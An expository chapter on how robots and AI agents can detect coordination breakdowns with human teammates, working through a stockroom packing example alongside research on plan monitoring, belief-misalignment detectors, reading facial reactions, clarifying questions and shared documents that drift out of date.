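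Asking more questions does not reliably improve the work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that on software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on the user increased. The useful questions were about information that affected the result and that the user was likely to have. For example, a packing robot could usefully ask the person which order they have started, but would do better to ask the office when the courier is due.

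*LHAW* and *Asking What Matters* used simulated users, and nobody answered the agents in AM-Bench, so these experiments can't show how a busy person would react. A simulated user will answer the fifth question as readily as the first, but a packer may have stopped listening by then, judging by the participants who ignored the random remarks in the GOMA experiment.

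## Detecting a breakdown from what teammates do

The robot has started on order B in silence. It put the chance that the person was also packing B at one in nine, too low to justify a ten-second message. Then the person takes a teapot from the right aisle. Someone packing B would do this with probability 0.7 and someone packing A with probability 0.05, perhaps to move it out of the way. Bayes' rule, which gave the robot its first estimate, now gives

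*P*(B | teapot) = (0.7 × 1/9) ÷ (0.7 × 1/9 + 0.05 × 8/9) ≈ 0.64

If duplicated work wastes 60 seconds, the expected loss from silence rises from about 7 seconds to 38, so the robot should now speak.

The conclusion holds even if the robot is unsure what the person is doing. When it allowed that the person might be restocking, its beliefs were 0.67 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.25 for restocking. If someone restocking would pick up the teapot with probability 0.3, seeing the person pick it up changes these beliefs to 0.20 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.45 for restocking. The person is probably not packing A, so the robot can be fairly confident that its plan is wrong, but it doesn't know what has gone wrong, which is often harder to work out.

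The robot can also learn from an expected action that doesn't happen. Suppose a person packing A has a 0.9 probability of putting something in A's box within two minutes. If the box is still empty after that time, the evidence is ten times as likely under B as under A, which would raise the probability of B from the original one in nine to 0.56, even without the evidence from the teapot. The system in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) used missing events in a similar way. It followed a team of software agents through a simulated evacuation by listening to their routine messages, and it drew conclusions when an expected message did not arrive. A team of 11 agents sent about 100 messages per run, while announcing the start and end of every plan would have taken about 2,000.

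### Comparing teammates' plans

Tambe's helicopter pilots had a rule for deciding when to speak, but a pilot can't use it to report a problem it doesn't know about. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a mission in which two attackers and a scout had to fly to a waypoint, where the attackers were to land while the scout went ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so that attacker missed the waypoint and flew on behind the scout. None of the pilots noticed. Each took the lack of messages as a sign that the others were following the same plan, just as the person and the robot did when they both packed B. Human observers spotted the problem quickly because one attacker had landed and the other had not.

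Kaminka and Tambe gave the pilots a way to make the same comparison. They called it socially attentive monitoring, because it checks the relationships between teammates rather than their progress towards the goal. It has four steps:

1. **State the relationship that should hold.** All three pilots should be following the same team plan at any moment.
2. **Infer each teammate's plan from its behaviour.** The monitor has a library of plans and marks every one that fits what it sees. An attacker on the ground could be waiting at the waypoint.
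3. **Compare the plans.** The attacker still in the air is following the flight plan, and its teammate appears to be waiting at the waypoint, so they disagree.
4. **Diagnose the difference.** A pilot starts waiting only after detecting the waypoint, so the teammate on the ground must believe they have reached it. The attacker in the air does not believe this.

The attacker in the air can then adopt its teammate's belief and land, or check with the teammate first.

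A pilot can correctly detect a disagreement and still misdiagnose its cause. In another test case, the scout found the enemy and called the attackers forward, but the message was lost. The scout saw both attackers on the ground and guessed that headquarters had ordered them to halt, but they were still waiting for the scout's signal. If the scout acted on this guess, it might wait for headquarters to release them when it only needed to repeat its message.

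The method also misses failures that the whole team shares. If all three sensors fail, all the pilots fly past the waypoint, and comparing them shows no difference. Similarly, the person and the robot could divide the orders correctly and still miss the courier because both have the wrong time. Preliminary figures from Kaminka and Tambe suggest that at least 30% of the failures reported in their simulations involved a broken relationship between agents, which leaves many that this kind of comparison would not catch.

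### Missed failures and false alarms

A pilot's behaviour often fits more than one plan. An attacker lands both when it waits at the waypoint and when headquarters orders a halt. The scout flies forward whether or not it has detected the waypoint. A monitor therefore has to choose between interpretations, and Kaminka and Tambe rank these by a measure they call coherence:

coherence = number of agents ÷ number of different plans attributed to them

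Coherence is 3 if all three pilots are waiting at the waypoint, 1.5 if one of them is following a different plan, and 1 if each has its own plan.

A charitable monitor chooses the interpretation with the highest coherence. If the plans it considers always include each pilot's true plan, it never raises a false alarm, because when the pilots agree, an interpretation in which they agree is available and no other can score higher. A suspicious monitor chooses the interpretation with the lowest coherence. Under the same condition, it never misses a disagreement, because when the pilots disagree, the interpretation it chooses can't score higher than the true one.

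The table shows how the two kinds of monitor performed under every combination of sensor failures at the waypoint. The last column gives the results when the scout did the monitoring.

| Who missed the waypoint | Do the pilots disagree? | Attacker 1, charitable | Attacker 1, suspicious | Scout, charitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Correct | False alarm | Correct |
| Attacker 1 | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
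| Attacker 2 | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Both attackers | Yes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Scout | Yes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Attacker 1 and scout | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Attacker 2 and scout | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| All three | No | Correct | False alarm | Correct |

Attacker 1 cannot get every case right because the scout looks the same to it whether or not the scout has detected the waypoint. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based on coherence alone can avoid both kinds of error. If agreement and disagreement produce the same observations, the rule must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong in one case. The robot has this problem whenever the person picks up a mug that is on both lists.

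One remedy is to keep both the charitable and the suspicious interpretation. The team disagrees if even the charitable one contains a disagreement, and agrees if even the suspicious one contains none. The monitor needs to ask only when the two interpretations conflict, which happened in four of the eight cases.

### Why it helps if everyone watches

The scout detected both of the failures that attacker 1 missed. It could do so because the attackers fly under one plan and land under the other, which makes their behaviour easier to read than the scout's. If all the pilots monitor one another charitably, each disagreement at the waypoint is detected by at least one of them, and none raises a false alarm.

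Kaminka and Tambe prove that this holds more generally, under certain conditions:

- The whole team is supposed to follow one team plan at a time, without sub-teams that have plans of their own.
- For any two team plans, at least one member, whom they call a key agent, behaves visibly differently under one than under the other.
- Every member watches the key agents and interprets what it sees charitably.
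- Each member's list of possible plans for a teammate always includes the true one.

The theorem guarantees only that somebody will notice. That member still has to tell the others or correct the problem itself.

The stockroom has two possible team plans. In one, the robot packs B and the person packs A, and in the other they swap. When both pack B, the robot is following the first plan and the person the second. Both are key agents as long as they handle items that appear on only one list. But the second condition fails while the person is collecting mugs and tape, the third while the person is facing the shelves, and the fourth if the person is restocking and the robot has not considered that possibility. Designers can look for such moments in advance. Kaminka and Tambe suggest marking the points where no key agent exists and having the agents communicate there.

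#### When doing the same thing is the failure

The robot could instead check a simpler rule, that the two of them should never pack the same order. Kaminka and Tambe also studied relationships of this kind, such as helicopters that must take turns coming out from behind a hill to shoot. Here teammates fail when they do the same thing, so the two interpretations have the opposite effects. Assuming that teammates are doing different things avoids false alarms, and assuming they are doing the same thing avoids misses. Kaminka and Tambe did not manage to extend the theorem about distributed monitoring to this case. A designer who wants the theorem's guarantee would do better to have the robot check whether both parties are following the same division of labour.

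Human teams duplicate work too. *Barriers to Robust and Effective Human-Agent Teamwork* (Gao and Cummings, 2014) analysed ten teams of three people who sent simulated unmanned vehicles to identify targets, then destroy them or drop aid. When each operator had one vehicle of every type, several sometimes sent the same type to the same target. In one case, an operator assigned vehicles to four targets that teammates had already claimed. All of that operator's vehicles ended up idle, while another target had nobody assigned to it.

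In Gao and Cummings's model, each operator takes a target if they believe their own vehicle is the closest one available. If their information about the others is out of date, two operators can both believe this and duplicate the work. Operators could see their teammates' vehicles by holding down a button, but checking took time. Teams that sent more chat messages tended to leave targets waiting for less time (*r* = −.43), but the number of messages did not correlate significantly with how long targets took to complete.

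### Estimating what each person believes

Kaminka and Tambe's method treats a plan as either fitting an action or not. That works for software pilots but is too coarse for people. Someone packing order A occasionally picks up a teapot that belongs to order B, so the action fits both orders and a charitable monitor would not report a breakdown. The robot needs to consider that a person is 14 times as likely to pick up the teapot when packing B.

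*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that uses such probabilities. In one example, heart surgery patients receive heparin to stop their blood from clotting, and later protamine to reverse the effect. The anaesthetist gives heparin all at once but has to give protamine gradually, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee may assume that both drugs are given the same way, and the surgeon, on the other side of a sterile drape, may not see the mistake.

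The detector does not assume that the team has one shared belief. It estimates each member's belief separately from that member's own actions:

*P*(belief | actions) ∝ *P*(belief) × product over steps of *P*(action | situation, belief)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the detector has to scale the results to add up to 1. It then takes the most probable belief for each member and reports a misalignment if these differ. A system that monitors two people has to estimate both of their plans, but the stockroom robot already knows its own plan and only has to estimate its teammate's.

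Seo and colleagues simulated 300 operations, and the surgeon and trainee had different beliefs about the dose in 155 of them. When the surgeon asked for protamine, the detector had to decide whether their beliefs differed, before the trainee could do any harm. Its main clue was how much the trainee had communicated, because the simulation made trainees with the right belief talk more.

It caught 119 of the 155 misalignments, or 77%, and its overall accuracy was 66.3%. From these figures it is possible to work out the false alarms. An accuracy of 66.3% means about 199 correct answers, of which 119 were misalignments. The other 80 were operations in which the team agreed. There were 145 of those, so the detector must have raised about 65 false alarms:

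| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beliefs differed | 119 | 36 | 155 |
| Beliefs matched | about 65 | about 80 | 145 |

The detector therefore raised an alarm in about 45% of the operations where nothing was wrong. About 65% of its alarms were still correct, because misalignment was common in the simulation. If only one operation in 20 involved a misalignment, the same error rates would produce about 11 false alarms for every correct one.

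Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when a mistake could kill someone. This is reasonable for a single alarm, since a ten-second question is worth asking if it could prevent a fatal dose. It is less convincing over hundreds of operations, because staff may stop listening to the alarms, as people did with the random remarks in the GOMA experiment.

The detector did better when it observed for longer. After observing the whole operation, it identified every misalignment, but by then the trainee had given the drug. In a second simulation, one nurse asked another to fetch either sutures or a scalpel, and the detector could register the request but not which item it was for. It caught 76% of the misunderstandings within five steps of the request and 98.5% by the end.

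All these teams were simulated, and the detector had a complete record of their actions and the same probabilities that generated their behaviour. With real people, someone would have to estimate those probabilities, and the results can be sensitive to the estimates. For example, if a person packing A would pick up the teapot with probability 0.2 rather than 0.05, the robot's belief in B rises only to 0.30.

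At a probability of 0.30, the detector would not flag a breakdown, because A is still the more probable order. But the expected loss is 0.30 × 60 = 18 seconds, and a message takes only ten, so the robot should speak. A stockroom robot would do better to weigh the probability of a breakdown against the time a mistake would waste than to wait until a breakdown is more likely than not.

### Ordinary disorder

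Teammates rarely change plans at the same moment, so a brief disagreement is normal. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long these disagreements lasted in simulated soccer, from when one player switched plans until the whole group agreed again. In a game of 6,000 time steps, the goalkeeping group of their 1997 team took an average of 5.8 steps to agree again when the players could communicate and 32.8 when they could not. Their 1998 team, whose players were better at observing the field, took 3.7 and 13.3. A detector that raised an alarm at the first mismatch would often interrupt players who were about to agree anyway. It would be better to wait until a disagreement has lasted longer than usual, unless someone is about to do something hard to undo.

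A detector might also look for a change in how the team works, without trying to infer anyone's plan. If the person and the robot usually alternate at the bench and suddenly stop, something may be wrong. David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, provide evidence against treating such changes as breakdowns. They studied nine teams of four master's students who practised resuscitating a simulated patient during an eight-week course. The researchers sorted what the students said into 14 types of behaviour, such as giving an instruction or acknowledging one, and noted whether the leader or a follower was speaking. They then measured how disordered each stretch of the conversation was by its entropy:

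*H* = −sum of *p* × ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of each type of behaviour in the stretch. If a team leader gives ten instructions and a follower acknowledges each one, *H* is 0.69. If 20 remarks are spread evenly over ten types, *H* is 2.30. The researchers moved a window of 21 to 26 remarks through each session and treated peaks in entropy as transitions between orderly and disorderly phases.

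Instructors rated the performance of teams with more of these peaks higher. The frequency of peaks accounted for 46% of the variation in performance before training and 49% after it. An alarm that went off at every peak would therefore have interrupted the best teams most often. After training, the better teams also spent more time in orderly phases, although the statistics printed for that result are inconsistent. All these figures are uncertain because there were only nine teams.

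The teams' behaviour during disorder may be a better warning sign. The stronger teams kept giving and acknowledging instructions, and were more willing to speak up. In the weaker teams, acknowledgements fell from 17% of all behaviour in orderly phases to 3% in disorderly ones. Some weaker teams also took a long time to become orderly again, or never did. This suggests that a change of routine while a person and a robot are packing is no cause for concern if the person still responds to the robot and the work soon settles down. It is more concerning if the robot says "I'll take the glasses" during a rush and gets no reply.

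### Reading people's reactions

The methods above require the robot to have some model of the task. The robot could instead rely on the person, who may frown, go quiet or say "oh no" when it does something unexpected. The person has already compared what the robot did with what they expected, so the robot only has to notice the reaction.

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that detects possible errors from a person's reactions. Software tracks the person's facial movements and flags a possible error if more than half of a four-second window looks like a reaction to an error. A language model also checks speech for remarks such as "you missed it". If the robot is moving or has moved within the past three seconds when a possible error is detected, it pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"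 If the person says that all is well, the robot temporarily becomes less sensitive.

The researchers tested it with 28 people. Half worked with the version that watched for reactions, and half with a version that relied entirely on them to report errors. In a packing task, the robot deliberately put a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. The first version detected packing errors after 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds for the second. In an assembly task, the times were 9.0 and 11.2 seconds. Participants were also more satisfied with how the first version handled errors and rated it a better teammate.

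It detected every error in both tasks, but people's reactions accounted for only 54% of its detections in the packing task and 38% in the assembly task. People reported the rest themselves. The researchers also counted only the errors that participants said they had noticed. In the packing task, participants had told the robot where to put each item and had nothing to do but watch, so they were likely to notice a jar in the wrong box.

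#### Reactions outside the laboratory

People are more distracted in public places. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The users reacted to 42 of the robot's 43 errors, but many were looking at their phones, and the first visible reaction came an average of 19 seconds after the error, though this delay varied widely.

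They also reacted when nothing was wrong. People smiled after 60% of errors, but they also smiled outside errors in 62% of their visits to the robot, so a smile is very weak evidence of a mistake. Other reactions were more informative:

| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of visits, outside errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot physically | 44% | 0% |
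| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, so their ratio doesn't exactly measure how strong the evidence is. Still, a robot could learn more from someone reaching in to help than from most facial expressions. If the person in the stockroom takes an item out of B's box and puts it back on the shelf, the robot should stop and ask why.

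Groups using the coffee robot made informative comments on 96% of the errors, compared with 15% for people on their own, because group members discussed the problem with each other. Groups also produced far more irrelevant talk. The stockroom is at a disadvantage because a person working alone with a robot has nobody to explain the problem to.

#### When people do not show it

In conversation, people may notice a mistake and give no visible sign of it. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, recorded 40 people talking to a robot that explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. They reported mistakes in 27% of exchanges.

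The researchers trained models to predict these answers from video of the participants' faces. The best model scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same approach scored 0.78 on clips of people who looked obviously confused, so the method could recognise confusion when people showed it. Seventeen human raters then watched 20 of the conversation clips without sound and judged 56% correctly. Answering "no mistake" every time would have been correct for 70% of the clips.

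Because people did no better than the software, a more capable model would probably not solve the problem without more information, such as what each party had said. But the experiment may have made reactions rarer than usual, because participants had a button for reporting mistakes and the mistakes had no consequences for them.

The ERR@HRI series of competitions shows more broadly how hard the problem is. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) provided data from 16 hours of conversations between people and either a robot or a voice assistant. The data covered facial and head movements, tone of voice, the words spoken and who was speaking when, which lets a model detect awkward pauses. Two teams did better than the organisers' own model, which detected 40% of the errors in the test conversations but raised 163 false alarms, or about eight per conversation.

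The organisers also distinguish between two kinds of error. In the first, the robot departs from its design, for example by failing to respond. In the second, it departs from what the user expects, and the user interrupts to correct it. They found 414 errors of the first kind and 224 of the second, with some overlap. The robot that packs B while the person packs B makes only the second kind. It is working as designed, so checking itself for faults would not reveal the problem.

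The 2026 competition, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used webcam videos recorded in people's homes and other everyday settings. Teams had to tell from people's faces whether they were watching something go wrong and whether, before seeing the outcome of an action, they expected it to end badly. The organisers' models did barely better than chance on the first task and only slightly better on the second. Three teams submitted models, and each beat the organisers on at least one task. A robot could use the second kind of prediction to pause before sealing a box if a viewer looks worried. But the labels recorded what people expected and not what happened, so the worry may be unfounded.

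An agent may detect breakdowns better once it has learned from a particular person's reactions. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a neck-worn camera to record facial movements from below the chin. Their model detected robot errors better than standard video-based methods, and it worked especially well on new data from people it had already learned from. A stockroom robot that works with the same few people every day could learn their reactions this way, if they are willing to wear a camera.

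Even an agent that read faces perfectly would have trouble detecting a breakdown its teammate hasn't noticed. If a person and a robot are packing the same order by mistake, the person expects to see the robot taking things off shelves, so their face may show no surprise until the two have packed most of the order twice.

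## Detecting a breakdown from conversation and shared documents

So far the person and the robot have worked side by side, where an unexpected teapot or an empty box could reveal a breakdown. Suppose instead that the person packs during the day and the robot packs overnight, and they coordinate through a chat and a shared plan. On Monday, the plan assigns order A to the person and order B to the robot. On Tuesday, the customer for B calls with a question, so the person posts in the chat that they will pack B and leave A for the robot. By evening, B is packed and on the loading bay, but nobody has updated the plan. The robot opens the plan, sees B assigned to it and packs B again, leaving A's box empty.

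Detectors based on actions are little help here, because the person had gone home before the robot started. The robot could inspect the loading bay, but work done through chats, plans and code repositories often leaves less to inspect. Code written from a misread plan can look finished, and nothing shows that a colleague never opened the plan. Most of the evidence is in what people and agents wrote and when they wrote it.

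Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when partners can't see each other's work. They had 40 people solve puzzles by text chat with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One partner could see the target pattern, and the other had to find the right four pieces among 24 and place them. Pairs matched the target more often when both could see the board. In earlier experiments, pairs of people who lost a shared view made up for it by talking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words with a shared view as without one. People who placed the pieces often wrote only "ok" or "done", which doesn't tell a partner who can't see the board whether the right piece is in the right place.

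### Four kinds of discrepancy

*Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) sorts the mismatches in a team's conversation into four kinds. The table gives an example message from a stockroom for each.

| Discrepancy | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported belief | No established fact or teammate's belief supports or contradicts it. | "The courier will be late today." Nobody has heard from the courier. |
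| False belief | An established fact contradicts it. | "There's no glass in B." The current order includes six wine glasses. |
| Contradiction | One teammate believes something and another believes the opposite. | "B is mine tonight," from the person, when the robot has B down as its own. |
| Omission | One teammate's picture of the work lacks something another believes. | "B is ready to pack," from a person who has promised the customer to hold it until Friday. |

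Each kind of breakdown needs different evidence. A detector can find a contradiction by comparing what two teammates have written. To identify a false belief, it needs an authoritative record, especially when both teammates share the mistake. Omissions are harder to detect because the evidence may be the absence of a message. The detector has to infer from a teammate's role what they should know, then check whether anything they have written reflects it.

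One mistake can also produce several discrepancies. On Tuesday night, the robot falsely believes that B still needs packing, which contradicts the person's belief. There is also an omission, because the robot's picture of the work lacks the change even though the person posted it.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz applied the scheme to twenty pairs of people playing a video game with four eight-minute levels, which had themes such as mountain rescue and poaching. Both players stood on the same tower. The Spotter had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far, while the Photographer had powerful binoculars but no descriptions. A language model tracked each player's beliefs, goals and commitments through the conversation and flagged discrepancies between them.

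It flagged 1,447 discrepancies in all, between 44 and 176 per pair. The average was 18 per level, or more than two a minute, so an agent that interrupted for every one would leave little time for the task. Most were omissions, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare. But the game gave each player information the other lacked, which made omissions likely. The proportions could be quite different in a team whose members can all read the same plan.

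The researchers then tested whether a pair's record predicted its last level, using a simple average:

predicted discrepancies at level 4 = (level 1 + level 2 + level 3) ÷ 3

For a pair with 20, 14 and 17 discrepancies, the prediction would be 17. Across the twenty pairs, predicted and actual totals correlated at .56, so the predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others. That would still help a manager decide which pair to watch, but it would not be evidence that one discrepancy leads to the next.

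The number of omissions changed least from level to level, whereas many pairs had far fewer contradictions by the end. Perhaps players tend to notice contradictions when they talk, while neither has a reason to bring up an omission.

The predictions were about later discrepancies. The evidence that discrepancies harm performance is much weaker and comes from comparing two pairs. The pair with more discrepancies scored 5 out of 19 for identifying targets, and the other scored 8.

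### Do language models check what people mean?

An agent could prevent some omissions by asking questions, but early chat models rarely did. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used 300 conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. At each turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and compared its reply with what the person had written. They counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledged the other person.

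GPT-3.5's replies were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and clarifying questions in 3%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11% of its messages and never asked a clarifying question. The researchers attribute part of the gap to preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

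GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later studies also found that models rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of real chats with OpenAI's models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, while users had to clarify things in 6% of theirs. In 45% of their messages, the assistants gave more than the user had asked for.

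*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on real requests with information removed. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". On requests this vague, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

Training a model to value useful questions worked much better than prompting it to ask more. With a prompt that encouraged questions, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked questions about 47% of the vaguest requests instead of 2%. But it also asked about 43% of the requests that were already complete, so its questions were a poor sign that anything was missing. The trained version asked about 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones, although the user who answered was simulated and always cooperative.

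Newer models do well when their instructions require them to clarify first. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models worked on 100 software projects based on paid freelance jobs. Each model questioned a simulated client until it was ready to start. One copy of the model then built the software, while another answered roughly five questions about what the client wanted. This tests whether the model could use the client's answers, which a count of its questions would not show.

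GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about requirements, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. Astra's software passed every test in 67% of the projects, and Fable's did in 60%. Coding mistakes could explain some of the failures, but small misunderstandings also add up. If a model had an independent 87.5% chance of getting each of five requirements right, it would get all five right in only 51% of projects (0.875⁵).

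### When a fluent reply hides a gap

A reply can sound attentive without showing that the agent has understood. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes 15 interviews led by a chatbot. The chatbot gave a bare acknowledgement in 27.1% of its turns and restated what the participant had said in 7.0%. Participants who praised its listening pointed to the restatements, while several participants noticed that it often repeated phrases like "wow, that's interesting".

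Restatements are also easier to check than general acknowledgments. If the person asks the robot to pack B but leave the glasses, "Understood, I'll take care of it" would fit almost any request. "I'll pack everything in B except the six glasses" gives the person something to correct. Even an accurate restatement is limited evidence, because a language model can repeat an instruction and then act on an old plan.

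Good questions can also create false confidence. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person received three answers, two of which the researchers had designed to break a stated requirement, such as a budget or a deadline.

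People whose assistant had asked them questions felt better understood than people whose assistant had asked nothing, and they spent 55 seconds reading each answer instead of 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and 76% of the correct answers, compared with 61%. Accepting more answers was partly reasonable, because the questions had let the assistant tailor its answers to their preferences, but the tailoring did not fix the broken requirements.

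Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Suppose the robot asks whether to wrap B's glasses in paper or foam, and the person chooses paper. The robot's plan then specifies paper but has the robot pack the glasses, which is the person's job. The person may see "paper", feel they have settled the matter, and miss the error in who does the packing.

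### How shared documents drift

Even a correct understanding can go out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that agreement may not last when an agent can revise its plans and goals as it works. People revise theirs too, as the person did after Tuesday's phone call.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied this problem in two teams and in their own workspace (*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, 2026). The first team worked with biological data and kept its notes, specifications and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could use. The repository did not highlight changes, and members did not always check it for updates. Agents did not reliably bring up relevant earlier material. When one member passed agent-written code to another, the code often showed what the agent had done but not why.

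The second team did machine-learning research and relied on regular meetings to stay aligned. Between meetings, members could believe they shared an objective while differing slightly on the priorities or on what would count as success, and they often didn't notice until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

The researchers' own workspace, which they call the Assembly, contained files of goals and specifications that agents consulted first. The team's thinking changed in meetings and drafts, but the team often didn't update those files. The workspace also contained transcripts of the meetings, but there were 186 of them, and it was hard to tell which material an agent was using. An agent could therefore follow an outdated goal even when the workspace contained a record of the newer one, much as the robot followed Monday's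 plan even though Tuesday's message was in the chat.

Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle with four stages, though work need not go through them in strict order:

1. **Build.** The team establishes enough common ground to act. On Monday, the person and the robot divide the orders.
2. **Act.** They work on that basis, which changes the situation.
3. **Drift.** Their interpretations move apart. The person decides to swap orders, but the plan stays the same.
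4. **Rebuild.** They renew a workable basis for the next action, for instance by agreeing on who has which order now.

Drift becomes a problem when differences in understanding lead to incompatible actions. It can be harmless, as when two scientists interpret a result differently but still agree on the next experiment.

The cycle also explains why a bigger archive may not help. Monday's plan accurately records what the person and the robot agreed that day, but the robot also needs information about whether the plan still applies. Lindley and colleagues call this kind of information a coordination property. Other examples are whether everyone accepts a goal and whether a later decision has replaced it. The answers can differ between teammates, so a single "current" label on a file could hide a disagreement.

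#### Question loops

The biology team used a question loop to expose such differences before an agent acted on them. The agent asked structured questions one at a time, and the team had to settle each choice before the work began. Members described the routine as "plan, question, question, final plan, then go on". The answers fed into a written specification, which the agent used to write code or analyse data.

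The team often gathered around one session and debated the answers. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question. If the agent had asked only one of them, it would have received a clear answer and no hint that the other two disagreed. The discussion that followed also gave the members a common vocabulary and a better idea of where the work stood.

However, much of that discussion never reached the agent. One person usually controlled the keyboard, and the group often didn't record the reasons that had persuaded it. The specification might include the final choice but omit the objection that should make someone reconsider it later. Collecting each member's answer before the debate begins might help, since a confident first speaker can hide a disagreement, but the researchers did not test this.

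In the stockroom, "Who is packing B tonight?" would be a better question for such a loop than "Is the plan correct?", because the person could say yes to the second question while thinking of Tuesday's arrangement, and the robot could take the yes to mean Monday's.

#### Consequential moments

A team that questioned everything before every action would get little done. Lindley and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on what they call consequential moments. At such a moment, someone is about to act on a goal, plan or other record without being sure that it still applies, and a mistake would either be hard to reverse or carry over into other people's work. In short:

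consequential moment = uncertain status **and** (costly to undo **or** likely to spread)

The table applies this test to the robot.

| What the robot is about to do | Is the plan's status uncertain? | Would a mistake be costly to undo or spread? | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a liner in B's box | Yes, the plan is a day old and the chat has new messages. | No | No |
| Seal B and book the courier | Yes, for the same reason. | Costly to undo | Yes |
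| Copy the plan to three other robots | Yes, for the same reason. | Likely to spread | Yes |
| Seal B just after the person has confirmed the assignment | No | Costly to undo | No |

The test resembles Tambe's rule, which multiplies the chance of miscoordination by the loss it would cause. If there is a 5% chance that the plan is out of date and a mistake would waste 240 seconds, the expected loss is 12 seconds, slightly more than the ten seconds it takes to send a message. If the robot copies the plan to three others and all four repeat the mistake, the expected loss rises to 48 seconds. Lindley and colleagues give no numbers or thresholds, so a designer must still decide how much uncertainty is enough. They suggest signals to look for, such as an action that is hard to reverse or responsibility passing from one teammate to another. Handoffs and returns to work after a break are clear examples,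 and the robot's evening shift begins with both.

A harder problem is that the test works only if the agent has some reason to doubt the plan. In the Assembly, a stale goal file looked the same as a current one. An agent that treats every stored goal as current will never judge a moment to be consequential, even when it is about to do a lot of damage.

The evidence for the framework is also limited. Lindley and colleagues interviewed or observed four people in one team and seven in another, and their third case was their own work, which they might see too favourably. They used AI to help analyse the material. They drew the framework partly from these cases and have not yet tested it on new ones, so we don't know whether checking at consequential moments prevents more trouble than it causes. All three groups did office or laboratory work with software agents, so the framework may not apply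 as well in a stockroom.

### Signs an agent can check in text

Some of the best signs of a breakdown are in the person's next message. In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues analysed, 18% of users' messages corrected a misunderstanding and another 5% reworded an earlier request. When people talked to a human assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%, though the tasks also differed. In one set of logs, users had a 12% chance of correcting, rewording or restarting a request at the beginning of a conversation, and a 30% chance right after they had already done so. As with the pairs in the video game, this may be partly because some conversations are harder throughout.

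An agent can also check how a teammate responds to feedback. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) reports 400 conversations in which two GPT-4o agents solved puzzles that gave them different information, tools or roles. The agents succeeded in 60.5% of them. A critical sign of failure was that agents did not take in feedback from outside the conversation and kept repeating a strategy that had not worked. GPT-4o is an old model, but repetition after a failure is easy to spot in any agent's log.

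The absence of questions is a much weaker sign of a breakdown. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of British conversations in which only about 3.5% of turns led to a clarification request. An agent that treated every stretch without questions as a warning sign would therefore suspect a breakdown nearly all the time.

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, which an agent should consider before it raises an alarm.

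| Sign in the text | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages conflict. | The teammates hold contradictory beliefs. | The later message is a deliberate update. |
| A message conflicts with the order record. | The writer has a false belief. | The record is out of date. |
| Nothing on file supports a statement. | The writer is guessing. | The writer saw it or heard it directly. |
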